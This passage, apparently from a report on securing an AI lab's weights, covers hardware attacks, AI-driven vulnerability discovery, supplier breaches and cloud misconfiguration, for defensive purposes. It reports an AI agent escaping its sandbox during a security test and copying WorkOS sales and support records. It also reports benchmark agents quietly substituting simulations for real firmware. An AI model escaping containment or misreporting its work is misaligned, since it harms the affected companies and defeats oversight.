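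NVIDIA released a fixed version. The lab can also read the toolkit's source and install a private patch, so an ordinary code audit is much more likely to succeed here than with firmware. Auditors should include the toolkit even if the lab's engineers think of it as part of the hardware.

### Flipped bits in accelerator memory

Some attacks exploit the physical behaviour of a chip. Memory stores each bit as a tiny electrical charge, and repeatedly reading the same rows of cells can disturb neighbouring rows until a bit changes. An attacker who runs a program on a shared accelerator can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to alter another user's memory.

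*GPUHammer* (2025) tested three NVIDIA accelerators for up to 30 hours on each section of memory. It produced eight bit flips in the RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and none in either the RTX 3080, a laptop card, or the A100, a data-centre chip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A single flip in the wrong place can corrupt a model's weights or a table that controls access to memory.

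*GPUBreach* (2026) used such flips on the A6000 to give the attacker's program privileges it should not have had. The attack assumes that error correction is off. Error correction stores extra bits and uses them to repair small errors, but it slows some work by up to 10% and takes up 6% of the memory. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that left it off by default on such cards. Turning it on is still sensible, but it is no longer a complete remedy, because *GPUThor* (2026) presents hammering patterns designed to get past it on the same family of cards.

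When *GPUBreach* appeared in May 2026, nobody had publicly shown a Rowhammer attack on server accelerators with HBM, the memory used in the most powerful training chips. A lab's workstations and cheaper servers are therefore more likely targets. The surest protection is not to run untrusted code on an accelerator that also holds something valuable.

### Confidential computing and TEE.fail

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights that a lab keeps in someone else's data centre from the people who work there. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected program, so that even someone who controls the operating system can't read it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what it is running, which the lab checks before sending the weights.

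In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published *TEE.fail*, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs) from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that the attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its motherboard slot. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, but the attack takes only about three minutes. Similar attacks a month earlier had worked only with an older type of memory.

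The researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation signing keys from Intel machines that had passed as fully up to date. Someone with one of these keys can run a job outside the protected area, where its data is readable, and still send the customer a valid attestation.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, because its design does not cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. This is a reasonable limit for a chip designer to set, but it leaves customers without protection from data-centre technicians, who are among the people they might most want protection from. The remedies are locked cages, cameras and control over who touches the machines.

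In a later case, Supermicro warned in *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) that someone with physical access could reopen a flaw in AMD's security processor by restoring firmware from before a 2024 patch. This time AMD supplied extra protection, although it considers this attack outside its threat model too.

### What AI models find without source code

A compiled program, or binary, consists of instructions for a processor. A disassembler makes them readable, and a decompiler tries to reconstruct something like the original source. The result usually lacks the comments and many of the names that help a reader understand code.

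*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers use the model to find flaws in closed-source programs. Mythos Preview first reconstructs plausible source code from the binary. Several runs of the model then search the reconstruction for flaws and check them against the original binary. Using this method, the model found attacks that could shut down servers remotely, ways to take over desktop operating systems, and firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones. The post gives no success rate for this work, and in April none of these flaws had been both patched and made public.

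In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues gave AI agents 12 core Windows components without source code or any indication of where to look. Each agent had a disassembler, a debugger and a copy of Windows to attack, and had to submit an input that crashed the system. Across all the experiments, the agents found 146 previously unknown defects that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later.

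In the comparison of seven models, 248 of 334 reports (74%) were valid and not duplicates. GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws at a model cost of about $37 each, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 19 at about $11 each. Many of the flaws would only crash the machine or leak data. The graders rated 64 of the 248 as likely to let an attacker run code or gain privileges.

These agents were far from finding all the flaws. On average, each model inspected only 9–27% of the functions in a component, and GPT-6 Sol found 43 of its 116 flaws in the last third of its budget. Three components that read disk images accounted for 75% of the findings, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the agents would do on other kinds of code.

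The conditions were also better than a firmware auditor can expect. Microsoft publishes symbols, files that list function names, for much of Windows. When Kim and colleagues removed the symbols, GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws, and without the disassembler it found 67% fewer. Firmware makers rarely publish symbols, and their code often needs special hardware to run.

Tools matter in other studies too. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent for Windows services that found all 64 vulnerable functions in a benchmark and produced a working crash in 67.5% of cases. The standard versions of Codex and Claude Code found 61 and 49 of the functions but confirmed none with a crash. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that found 90% of the flaws in a small benchmark of binaries without symbols. The test covered only one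 type of memory error.

*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 13 Android applications, with and without source code. With source code, the share of tests in which an agent broke a security rule rose only from 28.8% to 32.8%, but the number of distinct flaws found rose from 12 to 17. The benefit is probably larger for firmware, because most firmware keeps less of its structure after compilation than Android applications do.

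The evidence on real firmware is less encouraging. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) found that agents did much better when they could look in the firmware for flaws they had first suspected in related open-source code. Without related code to compare and a way to test their ideas, they often guessed. In one case, an agent reported an encryption flaw because the firmware contained blank keys, then withdrew the claim when the evidence did not support it.

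Running the firmware is another obstacle. *ReproBench* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce published flaws in internet-connected devices. In 45.3% of runs, the agents substituted a simulation for the real firmware. They succeeded with the real firmware only when the device used the same type of processor as the test machine. A lab's auditor should therefore check what an agent ran before accepting its proof.

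These audits miss bugs even with full source code. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) audited three open-source projects for the root of trust, the small part of a system that checks everything else at startup. One of them, Caliptra, is for data-centre chips. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs, including five in the design of a chip. But the system found only 10 of 34 known bugs in Caliptra's firmware with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Many such bugs cause no crash, like permission errors in web services. Deliberate protections against tampering can also look like mistakes, so an agent needs to know the project's design.

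### From a finding to a repaired server

AI models can find flaws in closed firmware, though less reliably than in open software. A lab with spare computing power can look for flaws in the firmware it depends on, and so can intruders. Keeping the source code secret therefore protects firmware less than it used to.

Publishing a finding is harder because licences often restrict reverse engineering, and a lab that has signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to warn other customers. Anthropic's researchers followed the rules of each vendor's bug bounty programme. For some findings they published only a cryptographic fingerprint, so that they can later prove what they had found without revealing it in the meantime.

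The lab usually can't repair a firmware flaw itself. Servers and accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This stops attackers from installing their own version, but it also stops the lab from running a private patch, as it could with an open-source library. The lab can report the flaw, switch off the affected feature, restrict access to it or replace the equipment. Sometimes the manufacturer can't repair the flaw either. MacDonald and colleagues point out that a chip's first startup code is fixed when the factory makes it, so a flaw there stays in every chip already sold.

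When a fix comes out, attackers can work back from it to an exploit, as with Firefox. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do this by comparing a compiled program with its patched version, without source code. The danger is greater for firmware, because owners may take weeks to install an update that requires a restart. Defenders can use the same comparison to see whether an update with vague release notes fixes a serious vulnerability.

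Finally, the lab has to know what is installed. The firmware file its agents examined may not match what is on the server, and altered firmware can report a false version number. Someone could also tamper with the hardware without changing the firmware, by adding a chip to a motherboard during shipping or, as in *TEE.fail*, putting a device next to the memory. No analysis of the code would reveal either.

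### What a lab can require, check and isolate

Much of this depends on the terms the lab agrees to before buying. The lab can ask for access to the source code, or for an independent firm to review it and report the results. RAND's benchmark for SL4 already includes source-code audits for hardware. The contract should also set deadlines for security fixes and allow the lab to test the equipment and report flaws. A manufacturer with more demand than it can supply may refuse these terms, but the lab can still prefer servers with an open root of trust. The reviewed code may also differ from the code that ships. The lab can check this only if the contract lets it build the firmware from the source it received and compare the result with the shipped file.

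Once the servers arrive, measured boot can check their firmware. Code fixed in the root of trust calculates a hash of the next piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then does the same for the one after it. In the design that MacDonald and colleagues describe, the chip derives its signing keys from a built-in secret and these hashes, so altered firmware gets different keys. The root of trust signs the list of hashes and sends it to another computer, which compares it with the values the lab has approved. A server that fails this check should get no weights or network access.

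The check can reject healthy servers and accept unsafe ones. Every legitimate update changes the hashes, so healthy servers fail if nobody updates the approved list, and engineers may be tempted to ignore the alarms. A rising number of exceptions is a warning sign. A vulnerable old version passes if it is still on the list, so the lab should remove old values promptly and block rollbacks. Stolen signing keys are worse, because a forged attestation looks exactly like a real one. The lab might notice the same identity in use in two places, but a careful thief would avoid that. Measured boot also reveals little about what happens after startup, such as a Rowhammer attack.

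Management controllers should be on a separate network that only a few administrators' machines can reach. In July 2026, researchers found more than 36,000 controllers on the open internet with a flaw known for 13 years, according to Network World's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (2026). A lab can look for its own exposed controllers with regular scans from outside its network, and an AI agent on an ordinary internal server can test whether any controller responds. But an intruder who already controls a server's operating system can attack that server's controller, as the AMI flaw allowed, and then try to reach others over the management network, so the network should block connections between controllers. A new administrator account on a controller, or a connection from one controller to another, suggests that an intruder has got past these defenses.

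Updates need planned downtime because a training run may use nearly every server for weeks. If the lab has N servers and S spares, and updates servers in batches of S that each take h hours to update and test, a full round takes about N/S × h hours. With 2,000 servers, 40 spares and two hours per batch, a round takes about 100 hours, and doubling the spares halves that time. Training can continue during the updates if the software can move work between servers. Otherwise the lab has to save the model's progress and pause training.

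The usual failure is postponing firmware updates, because managers can see what is lost by stopping a run but not the attack an update might prevent. The share of servers with old firmware then grows, so the lab should track that share for each server model. Manufacturers release fixes at different times, and some older models may never get one, in which case the lab should move those machines to work that involves no weights or secrets. An update can also leave a server unable to start, so the first batch should be small and include every model the lab uses.

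## Cloud, identity and software suppliers

A lab can unplug a suspect management controller on a server it owns, but much of what it depends on runs on other companies' machines. It rents computing from cloud companies, uses an identity provider for logins, and may keep its source code on GitHub and its internal conversations on Slack. An intruder who breaks into one of these suppliers may reach the lab without going through any code the lab wrote.

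OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, last updated in June 2026, names 19 outside companies that handle data from its business and API customers. Six provide cloud infrastructure. Anthropic's list had 20 companies in July, according to a copy archived by ConductAtlas (2026). Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Intercom and WorkOS are on both lists, so a break-in at any one of them could affect both labs. The lists cover only suppliers that handle customer data. They don't show which services the labs' own staff use to log in, so the labs probably have many more suppliers.

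### Who is responsible for what

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. The provider secures the service itself, and the customer secures what it puts there and decides who has access.

| Rented service | The supplier's part | The lab's part |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Buildings, hardware and the software that keeps customers apart | Operating systems, programs, permissions and data |
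| Identity provider | Checking users, signing logins and storing sessions | Who has an account, how they prove who they are, and what each login opens |
| Code hosting | Servers, storage and permission checks | Who can read each repository, and which applications connect to it |
| Chat | Servers, search and permission checks | Membership, connected applications and what people post |

How security work is divided between a lab and its cloud supplier depends on the service. A lab that rents a bare virtual machine has to patch the operating system, while the supplier of a managed database does that itself. Many cloud breaches come from settings that customers got wrong, and those settings are the lab's responsibility.

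A lab's auditing agents fail two of the four questions on the supplier's side. Suppliers rarely show customers their source code, and the programs run on the supplier's machines, where only its engineers can change them. Attacking the live service to look for flaws may break the contract or the law. Customers usually get an outside auditor's report instead, but it covers the supplier's security procedures and reveals little about flaws in the code.

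### How a login token works

Suppose a researcher opens the lab's internal documents site. The site sends their browser to the identity provider, which checks a password and a hardware key. The provider then creates a token, a short file that contains the researcher's identity, the organisation the account belongs to, the service the token is for and its expiry time. The provider signs the token with a private key that only it should have.

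The browser sends the token to the documents site. The site uses the provider's public key to check that the signature is genuine. It should also check that the token comes from the right organisation, is meant for this site and hasn't expired. If all the checks pass, the site lets the researcher in. The site never receives the password and usually doesn't contact the provider again.

Anyone who steals a provider's private signing key can forge a token for any user without that user's password or hardware key. Providers commonly use the same signing keys for many customers, so one theft can expose all of them. Replacing the stolen key stops the forgeries only once every service has stopped accepting the old one.

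Many services use a session store instead of a signed token, or after one. The service gives the browser a long random string and records which user it belongs to. An intruder who can read usable strings from the store can impersonate everyone who is logged in. A thief can also steal a single string from a user's computer. Okta, an identity provider, searched a collection of data stolen from infected computers and found 9,829 login tokens for Google accounts and 561 for Anthropic accounts. When the collection appeared online on 2 August 2026, 94% of the Google tokens were still valid, compared with 29% of the Anthropic ones. Part of the difference may come from how long each company lets a login last.

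### Credentials that worked in the wrong place

In 2023, a hacking group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the group took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Outlook.com. It also worked for government email because Microsoft's email developers had wrongly assumed that a shared library checked which kind of account a key was for.

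The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped because the process had caused a major outage. Nothing alerted its staff that a five-year-old key was still valid. The board found that other large cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked. Microsoft could not establish how the group got the key. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for more detailed logs and had written its own rule to detect unusual mailbox access.

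Two years later, the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for businesses. When Microsoft's services contacted each other, they used a special kind of token to act on behalf of users. Mollema could obtain one in his own test organisation, and an old programming interface failed to check which organisation the token came from. He could have used it to act as an administrator of almost any other company on Entra ID. The flaw, CVE-2025-55241, has the maximum severity score of 10. Reading a victim's data this way would have left no record in the victim's logs, so even a careful customer would not have received an alert like the State Department's. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw.

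In October 2026, a similar mistake helped an attacker at Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (2026), the attacker escaped from the isolated environment in which a customer's software is built and stole a credential from the build server. That credential was meant only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling system accepted it and let the attacker read records of other builds. One of these records led to a copy of Railway's source code, which the attacker's AI agents then searched for more ways in. The attacker eventually decrypted stored settings from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000.

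In all three cases, a system accepted a genuine credential or signature for something it was not meant to authorize. The missing checks were in the suppliers' code or configuration, so the suppliers' own AI audits might have found them, but their customers' audits could not have.

### Suppliers that store their customers' keys

Applications usually need passwords and keys for other services. Hosting companies store these as environment variables, settings that the application reads when it starts. This makes a hosting company an attractive target, since one intrusion gives the attacker keys to many other services.

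*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counted at least nine such companies that disclosed security incidents in October 2026. One was Northflank, which told customers on 30 October to assume that someone had decrypted all their environment variables. Northflank's *Status Page* (2026) adds that several users had confirmed that attackers had used their AI keys. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Northflank*, the company had still not said a day later how the attackers got in, how many customers they affected or which AI providers' keys they used. On 1 November Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for applications, disclosed that an attacker had reached some customers' environment variables. *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) says that the company had blocked the exploit and emailed the owners of affected accounts.

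Neither company has named a frontier lab among its affected customers, and neither is on OpenAI's or Anthropic's supplier list. A lab could still have used either one for work that involves no customer data, but there is no public evidence that the attackers reached a lab's systems through them.

The labs were affected mainly because the stolen keys gave access to their models. Railway believes the attacker wanted to sell the keys to people who would use them for distillation. It told the AI providers to revoke the keys, according to Cooper's *Security Disclosure* (2026). The thieves still ran up $740,000 in fraudulent charges, according to eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026).

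Read and McCarthy followed two keys stolen in one of the October breaches. Someone tested both within 30 minutes of the reported theft, then made a few calls each day to confirm they still worked. Heavy use of one key began four days later and reached about 800,000 calls in 30 hours before somebody shut it off.

Old systems and forgotten credentials made several of these thefts easier. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, was already retiring the system from which attackers may have taken users' OpenAI and Anthropic keys. At Zeabur, another hosting company, attackers used the company's own leaked credentials to read about 3.2 million stored variables. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired and that the company overlooked them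 when it replaced its credentials after an earlier breach in August. Zeabur is now closing down.

A supplier may also have standing permission to enter its customers' systems. In October, an attacker used credentials from a cloud account linked to Qubole, a data-processing service, to enter several customers' Amazon cloud accounts. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) explains that the customers had set up their accounts to trust Qubole's. The attacker copied files stored in the customers' accounts and tested any further credentials found there.

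Tokens that connect business applications carry the same risk. In 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to copy data from more than 700 companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. The tokens were sufficient proof of identity, so the attackers never faced multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof, according to a WorkOS blog post. A similar attack in June 2026 went through Klue, a market-research service, and exposed sales data from the security companies Huntress and Tanium, according to *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026).

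### Data held by suppliers

OpenAI used Mixpanel to analyse how people used its developer website. According to *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025), an attacker got into Mixpanel in November 2025 with a fraudulent text message. CX Today's *OpenAI Discloses Mixpanel Hack, Highlighting Risks in Third-Party Data Security* reports that the attacker may have obtained API users' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers. OpenAI says that some ChatGPT users may also have been affected, but that the attacker got no passwords, API keys or login tokens. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel in its products.

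The WorkOS incident could have been much more serious, because software companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use WorkOS to manage their business customers' logins. On 25 October 2026 an outsider got into an internal tool used by WorkOS's sales staff, and on 30 October copied records in bulk. The records contained business contacts, summaries of calls and support conversations, and information about how customers used WorkOS. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported no evidence of access to the production services, which handle the logins. A later investigation, checked by an independent forensics firm, confirmed that the incident affected only sales and support data. WorkOS has not publicly named the customers whose records were copied.

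According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the outsider was an AI agent that escaped from its isolated environment while a security researcher was using it for a cybersecurity test. The tool it accessed was reachable from the internet, accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own computers, and did not limit how fast anyone could request records. The researcher told WorkOS that the data had been deleted and never shared.

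| Supplier | What the intruder reached | Labs known to be customers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel | Profile data about OpenAI's users | OpenAI |
| WorkOS | Sales and support records | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Northflank | Customers' stored secrets | None |
| Trigger.dev | Environment variables of some customers | None |

Conversations can leak through a supplier too. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that attackers broke into Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, and accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, a note-taking service.

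### The case for large suppliers

Large suppliers have security teams that few customers could match. After the 2023 theft, Microsoft said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on security. It also moved its login signing keys into specialised hardware that replaces them automatically. Large suppliers also use the same AI models to look for flaws. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the launch partners of Project Glasswing.

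Cloud suppliers can also fix a flaw for all their customers at once. Mollema reported the Entra ID flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July without customers having to install anything. A lab that ran its own identity provider or code hosting would have to fix such flaws itself, and RAND expects home-made login systems to have more of them.

A supplier's security work can still leave its customers exposed, though. Microsoft's large security effort was well under way when an outsider found the Entra ID flaw in an interface Microsoft was already retiring. Suppliers also depend on code they didn't write. The libheif flaws that Hacktron investigated also affected Slack and GitHub, so a lab that relies on either inherits part of that exposure, however carefully it audits its own code. An intruder can also reach all of a supplier's customers through the same arrangement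 that lets the supplier protect them all at once, so attackers have reason to spend more on breaching a supplier.

A lab will rarely do better by building its own chat, email and ordinary login services than by renting them. The case for renting is weaker for services that hold model weights, because a state that wants the weights may be willing to spend heavily on breaking into a supplier. A lab can rent both kinds of service and still make sure that a breach of its chat, email or ordinary logins does not give access to the weights.

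### Preparing for a supplier's breach

The lab should first rank its suppliers by what an intruder could reach through each one. Spending is a poor guide, since a cheap add-on that can read every repository matters more than an expensive payroll system. An AI agent can draft the list from payment records, login logs and the applications that staff have connected to their accounts. People must then add what the records leave out, such as the suppliers' own suppliers. WorkOS's *Subprocessors*, for example, lists the companies that may handle data for WorkOS. The list should also show which suppliers other labs use. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at three AI developers involved the same outside company.

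Each supplier's tokens should give access to as little as possible and expire soon. If the lab replaces a key every T days and a thief steals it at a random moment, the stolen key works for another T/2 days on average, assuming nobody notices. A key replaced every 90 days gives the thief about 45 days, and one that lasts an hour gives about 30 minutes. With a one-day key, the thieves Read and McCarthy followed would have had no working key after four days. Short lifetimes don't help much if the intruder is still inside the supplier's systems and can collect each new token, or has stolen the signing key and can make new tokens.

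Encryption protects stored data only if the intruder can't also get the key. Railway encrypted its customers' variables, but its systems had to decrypt them to run the customers' applications, and the attacker was able to decrypt them too. A lab can keep its encryption keys in separate hardware under its own control, so a cloud supplier's storage system holds only unreadable files. Unusual requests for the keys then give the lab an early warning, and it can refuse them. But a rented machine that runs a model needs the weights in readable form, so this protects stored copies better than copies in use.

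Weight storage also needs a separate login. If the identity provider that controls access to chat and email also controls access to the weights, an intruder at the provider can reach both. The lab can require a second approval from a system the provider doesn't control, using hardware keys the lab issued itself. This slows researchers down somewhat. When this control fails, a common cause is an emergency account that someone created for times when the second system is down, and that accepts the ordinary login.

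Contracts should set a deadline for suppliers to report suspected as well as confirmed breaches, and specify what they must hand over, including the logs the lab needs for its own investigation. Northflank warned customers about two hours after its first alert, Railway after about 31 hours and WorkOS after three days, so a 24-hour deadline is demanding but possible. Mixpanel took about two weeks to give OpenAI the affected data.

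WorkOS took five days to discover the intruder, and a supplier can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The lab therefore needs its own records of how each supplier's tokens are used. An AI agent can check these records for a token used from a new place, at an odd hour or to read far more than usual. Engineers will learn to ignore the agent if it raises too many false alarms, so the lab should track how many alerts lead to a real finding.

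Finally, the lab has to practise cutting the supplier off. When Railway told customers to replace every stored secret, it had also paused all deployments. A customer that cancelled its old keys at once could have broken its application and had no way to update it. Railway did not restore builds for all customers until the next evening. A lab that had practised would know which applications it could move elsewhere and in what order to replace their keys.

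### WorkOS as an example

A lab might use WorkOS to log in its business customers' employees, which is the use Anthropic lists. It might also use WorkOS to update its record of each customer's users as people join and leave, which is probably what OpenAI means by "cross-domain identity management".

An intruder who controlled WorkOS's production service might be able to pose as an employee of any of these customers, or add a new user to a customer's workspace. That would expose conversations, documents and source code. It should not expose model weights, so once the lab had confirmed that no staff account accepts a login from WorkOS, it would rank WorkOS very high for customer data and low for weights.

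The lab can limit the damage in its own code. It should accept a login from WorkOS only for the customer the user is trying to reach, and only for that customer's registered email addresses. An AI code audit is well suited to testing these checks, because the lab wrote them. Before users export a large number of conversations, the lab can also ask them to prove their identity again through a method that doesn't rely on WorkOS. Encrypting the conversations won't stop an impostor whose login the lab accepts, because the lab will decrypt them for the impostor.

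The contract would require WorkOS to give notice within 24 hours, list the affected customers, and hold its own suppliers to the same duty. Under such a contract, the lab would have heard about the October intrusion by 31 October and could have warned its customers to expect convincing fraudulent messages, since the stolen records included details of real support conversations.

For the rehearsal, the lab disconnects WorkOS for a test customer and measures how long it takes to block new logins, end existing sessions and restore access. To restore access, it could connect directly to the customer's own identity provider, which is safe but takes time to set up for each customer. Login codes sent by email are quicker but usually weaker, since an intruder who has already broken into someone's email could use them to log in. While WorkOS is disconnected, the lab also isn't notified when people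 leave the customer's company, so the customer's administrators have to remove them by hand.

The lab may also find during the rehearsal that its session records don't show which logins came through WorkOS. In a real breach, it would then have to log out every user, including those who hadn't logged in through WorkOS.

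## Cloud misconfiguration and excess permissions

A misconfiguration is a setting that grants access nobody meant to grant. The software itself works as designed, so a code audit won't reveal the mistake. The single sign-on weakness at OpenAI may have been a misconfiguration. A lab controls its own cloud settings, so once it finds a wrong one, it can correct it in minutes without waiting for a supplier.

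### How three reasonable permissions open a weights bucket

When someone requests a file from a cloud service, the service checks several sets of rules. Some are attached to the person, often through a group whose members share the same permissions. Others are attached to the storage or apply to the whole company. Network rules limit which machines can connect, and most of these rules have exceptions. A program usually acts under a role, a set of permissions that people or programs can take on for a task. All these rules together determine whether a request succeeds at a given moment.

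Suppose a lab keeps model weights in a cloud storage bucket and hires a contractor to improve the charts that show researchers their test results.

| Permission | Why someone granted it |
|---|---|
| The contractors' group may start jobs on the evaluation machines | The contractor has to try the charts on real results |
| Anyone who starts a job there may run it under the evaluation role | Researchers were tired of waiting for an administrator |
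| The evaluation role may read the weights bucket | An evaluation has to load the model |

The contractor can now start a job under the evaluation role and have it read the weights. The contractor's own account has no permission to read the bucket, so a reviewer who looks at the bucket's rules will see only the evaluation role, which belongs there. Removing any one of the three permissions would close the gap. The least disruptive fix is to give contractors a separate role that can read results but not weights.

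Specialists know this pattern well. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) tests ways of scoring risky permissions, and one of its 13 families of scenarios is passing a role to a computing job. A network rule might still stop the job from sending the weights out of the lab, unless the rule has an exception for uploading charts.

### Drift

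When a company keeps its cloud settings as files in a repository, a tool creates the machines, networks and permissions that the files describe. The most popular is Terraform, with 62% of the market according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025). *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that a mistake in such a file takes effect exactly as written. Reviewing the files is useful only if the live systems match them.

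Drift is the growing gap between the access rules a company wrote down and those in force. For example, a training run stops at 2 a.m. because its machines can't read the saved weights. The engineer on call opens the cloud provider's website and lets every machine in the cluster read the storage bucket that holds them. The run resumes, and she plans to remove the extra access in the morning but forgets. The file in the repository still lists only the original roles, so an agent that audits it the next day finds nothing wrong.

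If the engineer edited a rule that Terraform manages, the next update may undo her change. That would close the gap but could stop the training run again. If she created a new role instead, Terraform doesn't track it, and it may remain for years. Yang and colleagues learned from interviews with a major cloud provider that engineers also bypass the written configuration to tune performance and debug live systems.

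AI can help bring the files up to date. Yang and colleagues built a system that reads the cloud provider's log of changes, infers what an engineer did, and rewrites the files to match. Across 372 cases of drift in five real projects, the system was right on the first attempt in 80% and within three attempts in 97%, compared with 49% and 71% for a standard Claude agent of the time.

However, the system treats the engineer's change as a good one. Copying the 2 a.m. change into the repository would make the files accurate but leave the weights open to the whole cluster, so somebody still has to decide whether the change should stay.

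### Exposures at AI companies

In each of these cases, outsiders raised the alarm.

| Case | Cause | Time open | What outsiders could reach | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | A sharing link that covered a whole storage account | Nearly three years | 38 terabytes of private data | Security researchers |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | A database on the internet with no login | Unknown | More than a million log entries, including chats and keys | Security researchers |
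| Leading AI companies, November 2025 | Credentials left on GitHub | Unknown | Company accounts, private models and training data | Security researchers |
| Anthropic's draft files, March 2026 | Uploads that were public by default | Unknown | Close to 3,000 unpublished files | A news magazine |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, March 2026 | A debugging file in a public release | Hours | About 500,000 lines of source code | A security researcher |

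The oldest case began when Microsoft researchers posted a link on GitHub so that others could download image-recognition models. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the link also gave access to backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Anyone with the link could change files as well as read them, so an attacker could have put malicious code into the models. An administrator who inspected the storage account would have thought it was private, because Azure, Microsoft's cloud, kept no record of such links. The link was due to expire in October 2021, but someone extended it to 2051.

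Microsoft (2023) confirmed the exposure and said it involved no customer data. The company's own scanner had flagged the link, but the finding was marked as a false positive.

Researchers at Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, on which anyone could run commands. They listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, then looked for services on network ports that ordinary websites don't use. Wiz says they found the database "within minutes". Its logs began on 6 January, and DeepSeek had closed it by the time Fortune (2025) reported the discovery on 31 January.

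Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reports that the content management system (CMS) for Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone set it to private. An outside company supplied the software, but Anthropic controlled this setting. The exposed files included a draft announcement of the model that became Claude Mythos. After Fortune contacted Anthropic, the company restricted access and blamed "human error in the CMS configuration". It said the material did not involve customer data or its core infrastructure.

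Five days later, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its coding agent, with a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program to its original source. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) says the map pointed to a full, publicly downloadable copy of the source in an Anthropic storage bucket. Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026) instead describes the source as part of the npm upload itself. If InfoQ is right, a private bucket would have prevented most of the damage.

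Anthropic confirmed the leak and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual deployment step, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. Anthropic withdrew the package within hours, but people had already copied the code more than 41,000 times, according to WeAreDevelopers. The harm is debatable, because the compressed program was already public and a determined reader could have studied it. But the original code is much easier to understand, and it described unreleased features. A similar leak had happened in February 2025, so Anthropic had had a year to add a check, such as the single command that lists a package's files before it is published.

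Wiz's *Exposure Report* examined the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, for working credentials leaked on GitHub. Of the companies with a GitHub presence, 65% had leaked at least one. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) dates the study to November 2025. One leaked token gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company Wiz does not name. Of all these cases, that leak came closest to exposing valuable weights.

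An ordinary scan of a company's repositories would have missed many of these secrets. Wiz also searched old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories, build logs and employees' personal projects. One company had leaked a credential despite having no public repositories. Wiz sells cloud security, and outsiders can't check the 65% because it names few of the companies. But LangChain and ElevenLabs, which it does name, fixed their leaks promptly. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company or got no reply.

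### How well AI reviews cloud settings

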